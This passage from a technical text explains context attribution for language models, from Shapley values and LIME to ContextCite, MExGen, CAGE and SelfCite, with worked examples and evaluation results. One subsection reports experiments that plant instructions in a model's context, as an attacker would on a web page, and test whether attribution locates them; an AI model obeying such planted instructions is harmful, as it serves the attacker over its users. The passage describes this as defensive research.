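Direct queries require a question. Many people use feature attribution before they have one, when they suspect that something is wrong with a model but don't know what to look for. The usefulness of the scores then depends on how people interpret them.

### What people make of the scores

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using interpretability tools, then surveyed 197. The tools were SHAP plots and a type of model designed to be readable. Participants often trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed. Krishna and colleagues summarise the study's practical result as a failure to use the tools effectively to find faults in a model. The participants were trained in machine learning, so loan applicants or doctors would probably not do better without help.

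Making the model simpler doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Krishna and colleagues also cite experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly interpretable models could make people worse at noticing and correcting the models' mistakes.

Ribeiro and colleagues had more encouraging results with LIME. It highlighted the snow in the pictures, which led most students to the fault in the wolf classifier. But snow is visible and occupies a definite part of the picture. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the harder case, in which the user doesn't know in advance what the misleading cue might be. They trained image models that verifiably relied on artificial cues, then tested whether feature attributions and two other kinds of explanation revealed this. The explanations were ineffective when the user didn't know the cue, especially if it was hard to see, like a blurred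 background. Feature attributions also sometimes pointed to a misleading cue in models that didn't rely on it.

If a model relies on background blur, an attribution map can't highlight the blur separately from the background itself. The scores fall on the background, and a viewer may reasonably conclude that the model uses the objects in it. Someone who suspects the blur can test this directly by sharpening the images and running the model again, but the map alone gives no reason to do so.

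## Treating each passage of a prompt as a feature

Context attribution scores the passages of a prompt by their influence on a generated answer. A passage can be a sentence, a paragraph or a whole document. The methods that score the words of a message for a spam filter can also score these passages, but they need a numerical output like the one the filter returns. Because a language model may write a page of text, the analyst must first turn "the model wrote this answer" into a number.

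### The value function for passages

Suppose someone asks a model when and where a product launch takes place, and the prompt contains three passages:

- Date passage: "The launch is on 10 May."
- Venue passage: "We have booked the town hall in Leeds for the launch."
- Lunch passage: "Staff can order lunch until Friday."

The model answers: "The launch is on 10 May. It takes place in Leeds." To score the passages, the analyst takes these steps:

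1. Split the context into n passages, here three.
2. Keep the question and the model's answer word for word.
3. For a set S of passages, build a prompt from only those passages and the question.
4. Read off the probability that the model gives to the same answer after this prompt.

That probability is v(S). Let C_S be the context with only the passages in S, Q the question, and R the answer, with tokens r₁ to r_m. Then

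v(S) = p(R | C_S, Q) = Π p(r_t | C_S, Q, r₁, …, r_{t−1})

where the product runs over all m tokens. Because the wording of the answer stays the same, each v(S) takes a single run of the model. Leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values need nothing else, so they apply unchanged. Cohen-Wang and colleagues, whose ContextCite method fits a linear surrogate to this function, remove a passage by deleting its tokens, but note that a placeholder could replace them instead.

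Say the date passage raises the probability of the first sentence from 0.01 to 0.9, the venue passage raises that of the second from 0.02 to 0.8, and the lunch passage has no effect:

| Passages present | Probability of the answer | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0002 | −8.52 |
| date | 0.018 | −4.02 |
| venue | 0.008 | −4.83 |
| date, venue | 0.72 | −0.33 |

*TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) defines both the probability and its logarithm as possible value functions, and the choice changes the attributions here. On the log scale, the date passage adds 4.50 and the venue passage adds 3.69 in either order, so leave-one-out scores and Shapley values agree. On the probability scale, neither passage alone raises the answer's probability above 2%, so almost all of the increase comes from their interaction. Leave-one-out gives the two passages 0.71 and 0.70, which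 together are about twice the actual increase of 0.72. The Shapley values are 0.365 and 0.355, which sum to 0.72.

This interaction exists only because the answer's probability is a product, which the logarithm turns into a sum. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, also prefer log-probabilities, partly because these tend to behave more like a linear function of the input. They divide the total by the number of tokens to make scores comparable between long and short answers. Logarithms don't remove interactions between passages that bear on the same statement, such as two documents that give the same date.

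With no passages, the prompt still contains the question, so v(none) reflects the model's in-weights knowledge, what it learned in training and can state without the context. If the question is about the capital of France, v(none) may already be 0.98, and the passages can add at most 0.02. Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider this the right outcome, because no passage should get credit for an answer that came from training.

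### Scoring one statement within the answer

A reader who doubts that the launch is in Leeds wants to know where that sentence came from, not the whole answer. For a statement that runs from token r_i to token r_j, the value function becomes

v(S) = p(r_i, …, r_j | C_S, Q, r₁, …, r_{i−1})

The model receives the earlier part of its answer in the original wording, and the analyst measures only the probability of the selected tokens. For the sentence about Leeds, the venue passage still scores 3.69 on the log scale, but the date passage, which had the highest score for the whole answer, now scores 0.

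If we divide an answer into statements, the statements' log-probabilities add up to the answer's log-probability. Shapley values are additive, so a passage's score for the whole answer is the sum of its scores for the individual statements.

Analysts can also score the effect of each prompt token on each answer token. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, an introductory blog post, works through an example with an eight-token question and a six-token answer, which gives 48 scores. A 5,000-token context and a 200-token answer would give a million, so in practice analysts group tokens in both the context and the answer.

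### Choosing the size of a passage

Removing a small passage can make the text around it unclear. If the context reads "The launch is on 10 May. It starts at noon", deleting the first sentence leaves "It" with nothing to refer to. The first sentence may then get credit for an answer about the starting time. Whole documents are easier to remove cleanly, but a high score for a 20-page report doesn't help a reader find the relevant line.

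How we divide a prompt into passages also changes the scores. Suppose an answer needs three sentences, and v rises from 0 to 1 only when all three are present. Each sentence then has a Shapley value of 1/3. If the first two sentences form one paragraph, the third forms another, and we score paragraphs instead, each paragraph gets 1/2. The third sentence's score rises although the text is the same. A variant called the Owen value makes the two levels consistent by dividing each paragraph's credit among its own sentences. Here it gives the sentences 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

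Analysts can also start with large passages and subdivide only the important ones. Enouen and colleagues did this in 2023, going from documents to sentences to words. MExGen, the method of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, also uses paragraphs and phrases. After each round, it rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes −1 and the highest becomes 1:

ψ_s = 2 · (ξ_s − min ξ) / (max ξ − min ξ) − 1

where ξ_s is the score of passage s. It then subdivides the passages that are among the k highest and whose ψ reaches a threshold. Take four sentences with scores of 3.0, 1.2, 0.2 and −0.2. The rescaled scores are 1, −0.125, −0.75 and −1. With k = 2 and a threshold of 0, MExGen splits only the first sentence into words and keeps the others whole.

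For a context of 50 sentences with 20 words each, leave-one-out on single words takes 1,000 runs. Scoring the sentences first takes 50 runs. If two sentences qualify to be split into words, the next round scores 40 words and the other 48 sentences, for a total of 138 runs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses MExGen this way for questions about short paragraphs, scoring the sentences and then the words of the top sentence.

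Errors in the first round carry over to the next. If two sentences state the same date and the analyst uses leave-one-out, both may score 0, and MExGen then never scores their smaller parts. The rescaling always gives the highest-scoring passage a ψ of 1, even if no passage had much effect. An analyst should therefore check the original scores before interpreting the highlighted words.

MExGen can attribute outputs using leave-one-out, C-LIME or L-SHAP, all of which need a number of runs proportional to the number of passages. C-LIME fits a linear formula to about five or ten ablations per passage, each removing only a few passages. L-SHAP computes Shapley values from removals among neighbouring passages. In a deletion test on questions about short paragraphs with Llama-3-8B, the average damage to the answer was 57.0 for L-SHAP, 56.4 for C-LIME, 54.9 for leave-one-out and 38.5 for the SHAP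 library's own method for text (higher is better). Leave-one-out was also close behind in most of the other tests, so the more elaborate methods added little there. Contexts with more repetition would be a harder test.

### When the model returns only text

Reading off v(S) requires the probabilities of tokens the analyst chooses, which many commercial models don't provide. According to *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, GPT-5 and Claude returned no log-probabilities, and GPT-4 and Gemini returned only those of the most likely tokens. Monteiro Paes and colleagues explain that a short list isn't enough because removing an important passage can make the original answer so unlikely that its tokens drop off the list. The analyst then can't compute the score for the passages that matter most.

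MExGen instead has the model write a new answer from the shortened prompt and measures how similar it is to the original answer. One measure compares embeddings of the two answers. Another, BERTScore, matches their tokens by meaning. A third uses a separate model to predict whether one answer implies the other.

The paper illustrates this with a question about where the singer Beyoncé was born. The original answer is "She was born and raised in Houston". Without the relevant sentence, the model replies that the answer is not in the context, which scores 0.01. With part of the sentence left, it writes "She was born in Houston", which scores 0.4. This answer still gives the correct birthplace, but it scores lower because it omits "and raised". The scores can also miss small effects. If removing a passage lowers the answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.60, a model that always picks the likeliest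 token may still write the same text, and the passage scores 0.

Scores from text comparisons therefore only partly agree with scores from log-probabilities. Their rank correlations were between 0.43 and 0.58 in two experiments, one on summaries and one on questions. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log-probabilities where they are available. They consider the choice less clear where log-probabilities are unavailable, but found that BERTScore gave the explanations closest to those based on log-probabilities. They also showed explanations of summaries to 88 machine learning practitioners. Of these, 57% thought the BERTScore version better reflected how the model had written the summary, and 35% thought the log-probability version did. The participants judged by eye, so this result concerns the explanations' plausibility.

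### Random answers and the Shapley axioms

Generating new text brings in chance. Language models usually draw each token at random from the next-token probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers and different values of v(S). Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, examine which Shapley axioms survive this. With two passages, the Shapley values are

φ₁ = ½ [v(1) − v(none)] + ½ [v(1, 2) − v(2)]

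φ₂ = ½ [v(2) − v(none)] + ½ [v(1, 2) − v(1)]

When we add the two scores, v(1) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. But suppose the program generates a new answer each time it computes v(1), and gets 0.6 the first time and 0.4 the second. The total is then wrong by 0.1, and completeness fails. Averaging several answers for each set makes the error smaller, but two averages of random answers still differ.

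Naudot and colleagues restore completeness by storing the first result for each set of passages and reusing it. This also reduces the number of answers needed for an exact calculation with ten passages from 10,240 to 1,024. They acknowledge that storing the results can make the model look less random than it is.

They also prove that symmetry and the null player axiom hold with or without stored results, but the null player axiom guarantees a passage a score of zero only if adding it never changes the measured value. When answers are random, adding even an irrelevant passage nearly always changes that value. Storing results doesn't prevent this, because the sets with and without the passage each have their own random answer. An analyst who wants irrelevant passages to score near zero still has to average over many answers. If the model provides log-probabilities, using them to score the original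 answer avoids the problem, because computing them involves no random draw.

Another method in the same paper needs less computation. It computes Shapley values within a sliding window of neighbouring passages, keeps everything outside the window in the prompt, and averages the results. This breaks completeness and symmetry, and makes a passage's score depend partly on its position in the prompt. Suppose the first and second passages each give the same date, the third says which project it belongs to, and v is 1 if the third is present with at least one of the others, and 0 otherwise. The first two passages are interchangeable, but with a window of two, the first scores 0.5 and the second 0.25. The second passage's score is lower because it also shares a window with the third, where it scores 0 because the first passage already gives the date.

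### Passages that cause a statement and passages that support it

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, separate two meanings of "attribution". Contributive attribution identifies the sources that caused the model to produce a statement, while corroborative attribution identifies sources that support the statement, as a footnote should. People often confuse the two by reading a highlighted passage as evidence for the answer. Worledge and colleagues mainly discussed causes in the training data, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the distinction to the context.

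Suppose a passage reads "The launch will not be on 3 May, as first planned, but a week later", and the model answers "The launch is on 3 May". Deleting the passage might lower the answer's probability from 0.7 to 0.01, since the model has no other source for the date. The passage caused the answer even though it contradicts it. A search for supporting passages would find nothing, but a reader can use a contributive score to find the sentence that the model misread.

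A passage can also support a statement without having caused it. If a document says that Paris is the capital of France, it supports the model's answer, but deleting it changes almost nothing. The four combinations call for different readings:

| | The passage supports the statement | It doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Removing it makes the statement much less likely | The model probably used it correctly | The model may have misread it |
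| Removing it changes little | The model already knew, or another passage contains the same fact | The passage is probably irrelevant |

A passage can influence a statement without supporting it, and this isn't always a mistake. For example, a passage in French may make a French answer more likely without containing any of its facts. Ablation measures only influence, so to check for support, someone still has to compare the meaning of the passage with that of the statement.

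### The Attribution Contract

A language model's own earlier words are also part of its input. Nguyen argues that attribution scores for these models have no fixed meaning until the analyst specifies five things, which he calls an Attribution Contract. The table lists them for the passage scores above and for a different question about a single word from his example, in which a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir".

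| Element | Scoring passages for an answer | Explaining the next token, "noir" |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Log-probability of the answer | Log-probability of "noir" |
| What stays fixed | The question and the answer's wording | Nothing |
| Output | The answer or a statement in it | "noir" |
| Generation process | One token after another | One token after another |
| Eligible features | The passages | The prompt and "Le chien est" |

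When the model's own earlier words can receive credit, "Le chien est" gets much of the credit for "noir". When those words stay fixed and only the prompt can receive credit, the credit concentrates on "black". Both attributions can be right, since "Le chien est" makes a French adjective likely and "black" determines which colour it names.

Nguyen measured the effect with Integrated Gradients on 120 factual questions, which the language model OLMoE answered in up to 16 tokens. When he scored every token, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total absolute attribution, the question 25% and the general instructions 10%. Formatting tokens received the rest. He then fixed the earlier tokens and scored only the prompt. The rank correlation between the two sets of prompt scores was 0.63, and about half of the five highest-scoring prompt tokens changed. Dropping the earlier tokens'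 scores from the first calculation is therefore not equivalent to scoring only the prompt. The percentages come from one model's short answers, and longer answers contain more earlier text that could receive attribution.

The first map shows only which tokens helped predict the next one. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from such a map that the prompt hardly mattered. Suppose a summary contains an invented fact, and the map attributes the false word mostly to the words just before it. A developer who commits the fallacy might decide that the source document played no part and change how the model generates text. To find out whether a sentence in the document led to the false word, the developer has to keep the summary up to that point fixed and score the document's sentences.

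The contract also determines how to test the scores. If they explain the original answer, a deletion test should remove passages and recompute the probability of that same answer, rather than let the model write a new one, which would test something else. Nguyen doesn't prescribe a contract for each purpose, so the framework can show that scores don't match a question, but its users still have to choose the question.

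### Influence that passes through earlier text

Keeping the earlier text fixed can hide a passage's indirect influence. Suppose a prompt contains "Ann has 3 boxes", "Each box holds 4 pens", "She gives away 2 pens" and the question of how many pens are left. The model writes "Ann starts with 12 pens. She has 10 left." If we score the passages for the second statement alone, "12 pens" is still in the text the model has already written. The model can reach 10 without the sentences about the boxes, so both may score near zero, although the 12 came from them.

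Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, criticise context attribution methods for discarding this indirect influence. Scoring the whole answer would include it, because deleting "Ann has 3 boxes" makes the statement about 12 pens less likely. But the score would then mix the effects on both statements. To isolate the total effect on the final statement, we would have to let the earlier text change as well:

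p(10 left | C_S, Q) = Σ_g p(g | C_S, Q) · p(10 left | C_S, Q, g)

Here g stands for each text the model might write before the final statement. There are too many possible texts to list, so an analyst would have to generate many new answers for each set of passages.

Walker and Ewetz's method, CAGE, approximates the indirect influence from scores for the original text. It first scores each generated statement against the prompt and all earlier statements, replaces negative scores with zero, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. In the example, the statement about 12 pens might owe 0.5 to each sentence about the boxes. The final statement might owe 0.8 to the statement about 12 pens and 0.2 to "She gives away 2 pens". CAGE passes the 0.8 back in proportion, so each sentence about the boxes gets 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If A is the table of all these shares and I is the identity matrix, the total influences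 are

Y = A(I − A)⁻¹

which adds up the influence along every route through the text.

The researchers tested CAGE on school mathematics problems with irrelevant sentences inserted. They measured the fraction of original sentences whose credit was between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. When they scored sentences by removal on Llama 3 8B, this fraction rose from 0.26 without CAGE to 0.44 with it. It rose in 17 of 20 combinations of model and scoring method. However, the measure treats nearly equal credit as correct, but a model need not rely equally on every sentence. The inserted sentences were also easy to ignore because they all read "Unrelated sentence". Deletion tests don't assume equal credit, and in the main experiments CAGE improved the average result in all 80 comparisons. The average improvement was 11% on two datasets of facts and questions and 16% on the mathematics problems.

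Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as an abstraction rather than an account of the model's internal computation. Replacing negative scores with zero hides passages that made the answer less likely, as "meeting" did in the spam filter. Rescaling makes the prompt's shares add up to 1 for every statement that receives a score, however little the prompt mattered. If a model answers "Paris" almost entirely from knowledge stored in its weights, removing each passage may change the answer's log-probability by only a few thousandths, but CAGE will still divide the full credit among the passages.

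## ContextCite and sparse linear models of passage removal

ContextCite carries LIME's procedure over to the passages of a prompt. Cohen-Wang and colleagues published it in 2024 to find out whether a few dozen runs of a language model are enough to score a context of a hundred sentences. The method takes six steps:

1. Split the context into d passages, by default sentences.
2. Draw n random subsets of the passages, keeping each passage with probability 1/2.
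3. For each subset, run the model on the shortened prompt and record f, the probability of the original answer.
4. Convert each probability to a logit, g = log(f/(1 − f)).
5. Fit a linear formula to the logits with a lasso.
6. Read the weights of the formula as the scores.

If vᵢ is the list of ones and zeros for the i-th subset, the lasso looks for the weights w and the constant b that minimise

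(1/n) Σ (g(vᵢ) − w·vᵢ − b)² + λ Σ |wⱼ|

The first part is the average squared error, and the second is a penalty on large weights. The analyst sets the strength of the penalty with λ. The number of ablations, n, is usually between 32 and 256. The analyst can reuse the same runs for every statement in the answer and has to repeat only the regression.

In the product launch example, which has date, venue and lunch passages, the logit of the whole answer is −8.52 with neither the date nor the venue passage, −4.00 with only the date passage, −4.82 with only the venue passage and 0.94 with both. Fitting the formula to all eight subsets without a penalty gives weights of 5.14 for the date passage, 4.32 for the venue passage and 0 for the lunch passage. These are the Banzhaf values of the logit. The penalty then moves each weight towards zero by 2λ, stopping at zero. With λ = 0.1, the date and venue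 weights become 4.94 and 4.12, and an irrelevant passage that had a weight of 0.15 by chance would get exactly 0.

### Reasons for logits, sparsity and uniform sampling

If the linear formula were fitted to the probabilities in the launch example, it would predict an impossible −0.17 for an empty context. Logits avoid this because they can take any value. They have a small drawback here, which is that the date passage's effect depends on whether the venue passage is present. On the log-probability scale, the date passage adds 4.50 with or without the venue passage. On the logit scale, it adds 4.52 alone and 5.76 beside the venue passage, because the same change in log-probability produces a larger change in the logit as the probability approaches 1.

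The evidence for sparsity comes from experiments in which Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed sentences one at a time and called a sentence relevant if removing it changed the probability of a statement by a factor of at least two. In news summaries and in questions about Wikipedia articles, few sentences were relevant even when the context was long. The lasso suits this pattern because it tends to produce formulas with few nonzero weights. Without such a constraint, a formula for 98 sentences has 99 unknowns, so infinitely many formulas fit 32 ablations perfectly, and most of them predict new removals badly.

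If the effects are linear and sparse, a known result in statistics implies that the number of ablations needed is proportional to k·log(d), where k of the d passages are relevant. Going from 98 sentences to 980 therefore raises the number by only half. But the result doesn't give the constant of proportionality, and k is unknown in advance. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces replies in long conversations, applied ContextCite with 64 ablations to dialogues with a median of 77 sentences. The fit returned only a few nonzero weights, which may be too few when a reply draws on many earlier turns.

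ContextCite uses uniform sampling instead of LIME's proximity weights, so it amounts to LIME with a uniform kernel, as *TracLLM* (2025) points out. Each sentence is present in about 16 of 32 runs and absent from the rest, so every run provides some information about every sentence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried KernelSHAP's weights, but the sentences these ranked highest had less effect on the answer, especially when there were few ablations. With uniform sampling, however, the scores describe the model's behaviour when about half the context is missing, while a reader usually wants to know about the intact prompt.

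### Four clusters in an answer about Antarctica

The paper's main example is an answer about the weather in Antarctica that Llama-3-8B wrote from a context of 98 sentences. Using 32 ablations, ContextCite found two sentences that seemed responsible for most of the answer.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues then plotted the formula's predicted logit for each random subset against the logit the model returned. The points formed four clusters: one for subsets with both sentences, one for subsets with neither, and one for each sentence alone. The other 96 sentences only spread the points a little within each cluster. Since each sentence is present half the time, each cluster contains about a quarter of the subsets.

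The evidence for the linear formula is the position of the four clusters, since any two influential sentences would produce four. Removing both sentences lowered the logit by about the sum of the two separate drops, so all four clusters lay close to the line where prediction equals outcome. If either sentence had been enough on its own to produce the answer, the three clusters with at least one sentence present would have had nearly the same actual logit, and no choice of two weights could have matched all four clusters.

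### The top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score

Cohen-Wang and colleagues judge attributions by two measures. The first is the top-k log-probability drop. With T as the set of the k highest-scoring passages,

top-k drop = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without T, Q)

This is the comprehensiveness measure from the section on faithfulness, on a log scale. In the launch example, removing the date passage lowers the log-probability from −0.33 to −4.83, so the top-1 drop is 4.50. A method that ranked the lunch passage first would have a top-1 drop of 0.

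The second measure, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), comes from research on training data. It asks whether the scores predict the effects of random removals. For each of m random subsets, the analyst adds up the scores of the passages that remain, and then computes

LDS = ρ( actual probabilities, summed scores )

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. Here are four subsets and two methods. Method A uses the unpenalised scores above, and method B gives the date passage 1, the venue passage 4 and the lunch passage 2:

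| Passages kept | Actual probability | Sum for A | Sum for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| lunch | 0.0002 | 0 | 2 |
| venue | 0.008 | 4.32 | 4 |
| date, lunch | 0.018 | 5.14 | 3 |
| date, venue | 0.72 | 9.46 | 5 |

Method A puts the subsets in the right order, so its LDS is 1. Method B swaps the middle two, which lowers its LDS to 0.8. Unlike a deletion curve, the LDS depends on the relative sizes of the scores, since too large a score for one passage can put a subset in the wrong position. Doubling all the scores doesn't change the LDS, so it doesn't test their absolute size.

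### The evaluation of 2024 and a later retest

The original evaluation used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. In TyDi QA, the model answers a question from a whole Wikipedia article, which averages 166 sentences. In HotpotQA, it answers a question using facts from several short documents, and in CNN/DailyMail, it summarises a news article. Two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, wrote the answers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues attributed each sentence of an answer separately.

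They compared ContextCite with four simpler methods:

- leave-one-out;
- attention weights, averaged over the whole model and summed over each sentence's tokens;
- the size of the gradient with respect to a sentence's embeddings;
- the similarity in meaning between a sentence and the statement, according to a separate model.

With only 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat all four on both measures, and more ablations improved it further. Leave-one-out needs one ablation per sentence, or 166 for an average TyDi QA article. A smaller test on Llama-3-70B gave the same ranking. Scoring single words instead of sentences lowered the LDS, possibly because words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do.

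Attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) offer a likely reason in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. A model has many attention heads, each with its own weights, and a plain average mixes the heads that are useful for attribution with others that are much less so. When a related model, Phi-3.5-mini, answered a question about the distances of field goals in a football match, one head concentrated on exactly those distances in the match report, while two others concentrated on apparently unrelated words.

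In 2026, Trinh and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same datasets with Llama-3-8B and two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. ContextCite had the highest LDS in all nine combinations of model and dataset, between 0.77 and 0.97. But AttriBoT, a fast approximation of leave-one-out, had the largest top-1 drop in all six combinations with a Qwen model, though in none with Llama-3-8B.

Trinh and colleagues expected this split. The top-1 drop favors leave-one-out almost by definition, and the LDS tests predictions on the kind of random removals that ContextCite is trained on. The retest confirms that ContextCite predicts such removals well on newer models. It gives no reason to prefer ContextCite for finding out what happens when a single sentence is removed from the full prompt.

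### Verifying answers, pruning contexts and finding planted instructions

Cohen-Wang and colleagues then applied the scores in three experiments. The first two used 1,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches paired with Wikipedia articles. Llama-3-8B wrote short answers, and ContextCite scored the sentences with 256 ablations.

To verify an answer, the researchers had the model merge the question and its answer into one statement. They then showed it only the top-scoring sentences and asked whether the statement followed from them. For HotpotQA, they instead showed in full each short document that contained a top sentence. They used the probability of "yes" as the verification score and measured its quality by the AUC, the probability that a correct answer gets a higher score than a wrong one. On both datasets, the AUC was substantially higher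 with the top sentences than with the full context.

In the second experiment, the model answered the questions again using only the same selections. The new answers overlapped more with the correct ones, for selections of 2 to 16 sources on HotpotQA and 8 to 128 on Natural Questions. ContextCite selects the sentences behind the first answer, even if that answer is wrong, so pruning doesn't help with every error. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain that pruning keeps the error if the model relied on the wrong sentences, but removes the distraction if the model found the right ones and was distracted by irrelevant text. The improvement suggests that errors caused by distraction are common enough to matter.

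Both experiments compared the selection only with the full context. Any sensible shortening of the prompt may provide part of the benefit, and a low-compute search for sentences similar to the question might also have achieved some of it.

In the third experiment, the researchers hid an instruction in the context, as an attacker might do on a web page that an assistant reads. They checked whether ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score:

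| Planted text | Model | Cases | Ranked first | In the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten instruction | Phi-3-mini | 20 | 90% | 100% |
| String optimised to cause a refusal | Phi-3-mini | 22 | 85% | 85% |
| Instruction inside an optimised string | Llama-3-8B | 91 | 99% | 100% |

The paper reports that the planted text came first in more than 95% of cases. That is about right for all the cases combined, but most of them come from the last row, and the two tests on Phi-3-mini were small.

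In one miss, a handwritten instruction told the model to mention 10-ball in an answer about a champion pool player. The model did so but otherwise drew on the article, so other sentences deserved much of the attribution. In another, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, and ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. The test counted this as a failure, but the model refused even without the planted string, so ContextCite had probably found the real cause of the refusal.

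All the contexts in this experiment contained an attack, so the figures measure how well ContextCite locates a planted instruction that has worked. They don't measure how often it would raise a false alarm on a harmless context, which also has a highest-scoring sentence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose that a person inspect the top sentences, which suits cases where someone already finds an answer suspicious.

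### What a linear fit assumes and how to check it

ContextCite's formula assumes that each passage adds a fixed amount to the logit, whatever else the context contains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this assumption to fail when several passages contain the same information. In the earlier example, two documents state the same date, and the answer has a probability of 0.9 with either or both and 0.1 with neither. The fit gives each document a score of 2.20 and predicts a probability of 0.96 with both documents and 0.75 with one, while the actual probability is 0.9 in both cases. These scores are still better than those from leave-one-out, which gives both documents zero.

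More copies make the problem worse. With five copies of the date, a random subset omits all five once in 32 draws on average, so there is a 36% chance that none of 32 ablations omits them all. In that case, the model's output probability never changes and all five documents score zero.

A user can test the formula by drawing new random subsets, running the model on them and comparing the results with the formula's predictions. The original ablations can't serve as the test, because with more sentences than ablations the fit can look perfect by accident. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest the LDS for this check, but it compares only the order of the logits. For the two documents with the same date, the LDS over the four possible subsets is 0.82, although every predicted logit is off by 1.10. Comparing the logits themselves as well would expose the error.

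Random held-out removals can also miss the same cases as the original ones. In the example with five copies, most held-out removals would again leave at least one copy in place, so a formula that predicts no change would look accurate. Running the model once with no passages would show the drop to 0.1, so it makes sense to include that run in the check whenever all the scores are low.

In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) object that surrogate methods such as ContextCite have no formal guarantee of accuracy. Their algorithm estimates the results of all single removals to within a chosen error, and the number of runs it needs doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. The guarantee holds if the model's output changes smoothly enough as tokens are gradually faded out, and the algorithm needs access to the model's internals. The guarantee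 covers leave-one-out results, which miss the influence of duplicated passages even when computed exactly.

### SelfCite: training a model to cite by removal effects

Many assistants write citations into their answers, but a model that cites a sentence need not have used it. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use the effects of removal to train models to cite better. Their models write a statement and then the numbers of the sentences it rests on. If r is the statement, C the context and E the cited sentences, the reward is the sum of two terms:

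necessity = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

sufficiency = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

The term log p(r | C) cancels, which leaves

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

Each candidate citation therefore takes two runs, however long the context is. For the statement that the launch takes place in Leeds, citing the venue passage scores log 0.8 − log 0.02 = 3.69, and citing the lunch passage scores −3.69. But citing all three passages also scores 3.69, because the reward doesn't penalize irrelevant sentences. Chuang and colleagues therefore limit citation length. They also add random nearby sentences to the rejected examples in training, so that the model can't learn to prefer longer citations. Without this correction, the average citation grew from 106 tokens to 153, and citation quality on HotpotQA fell from 71.5 to 60.5.

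They used the reward in two ways. In the first, the model writes ten candidate citations for each statement and keeps the one with the highest reward. In the second, the researchers train the model on about 2,000 documents with questions to prefer the winning citations over its original ones, so that it no longer needs the ten candidates. The starting point was LongCite-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had already trained on 45,000 examples with citations. The table gives the average citation F1 on five tasks with long documents, where a maximum of 100 means that the citations fully support the statements and contain nothing irrelevant:

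| Method | Citation F1 |
|---|---|
| ContextCite, 32 ablations | 64.3 |
| ContextCite, 256 ablations | 68.9 |
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 |
| LongCite-8B, best of ten candidates | 77.5 |
| LongCite-8B after preference training | 77.9 |
| Both | 79.1 |

A commercial citation service from Anthropic, built on a much larger model, scored 81.3 in the same test. Chuang and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on 11,000 citations that ContextCite had produced, instead of the 45,000 examples. This model scored 65.7, and 71.5 after both uses of the reward. The reward therefore helps even without annotations, but starting with the 45,000 examples helped more.

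The comparison puts ContextCite at a disadvantage because another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether the cited sentences supported each statement, which is corroborative attribution, while ContextCite looks for the sentences that caused the statement. For the same reason, the gains show that removal effects are a useful guide to supporting sentences, but not whether the trained model cites what it used. Later evidence gives some reason to doubt that it does. In *Cited but Unused* (2026), leave-one-out scores and rewards of this kind distinguished use of the context from in-weights knowledge with an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.67, where guessing gives 0.5.

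## Tracing outputs through long contexts at an affordable cost

Each ablation requires running the language model on the rest of the prompt, so the compute needed for an attribution depends on both the number of shortened prompts and their length. The table lists the number of runs for contexts of 10 and 200 passages and, for the larger context, the total number of words the model has to process if each passage has 100 words. The sampled Shapley values use 20 random orders, and the linear fit uses 64 ablations, ContextCite's default.

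| Method | Runs, 10 passages | Runs, 200 passages | Words processed, 200 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each passage alone | 10 | 200 | 20,000 |
| Sparse linear fit | 64 | 64 | 640,000 |
| Leave-one-out | 11 | 201 | 4 million |
| Sampled Shapley | 182 | 3,982 | 40 million |
| Exact Shapley | 1,024 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 1.6 × 10⁶⁴ |

Scoring each passage alone takes almost as many runs as leave-one-out, but leave-one-out processes 200 times as many words because each prompt contains nearly the whole context. Doubling the context length quadruples the number of words processed for leave-one-out and sampled Shapley values, since both need twice as many runs and each prompt is twice as long. For the linear fit, the number of words only doubles, as long as 64 ablations are still enough.

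### Exact Shapley values for a few documents

The exact calculation is practical when a search program has added only a few documents to the prompt. With six documents, it takes 64 runs, the same number as the linear fit, and has no sampling error.

Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) used Shapley values in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* to test whether language models rely on the documents that the search program ranks highest. They computed exact values only for sets of five documents, to check an estimate that needs fewer model runs. In their main experiments, which used ten documents, they ran the model on 100 of the 1,024 subsets, drawn in complementary pairs so that each document is in exactly one subset of each pair. They then applied KernelSHAP to many random samples of the stored results and averaged the scores, which requires no further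 runs. On the sets of five documents, these averages were closer to the exact values than the scores from a single KernelSHAP fit.

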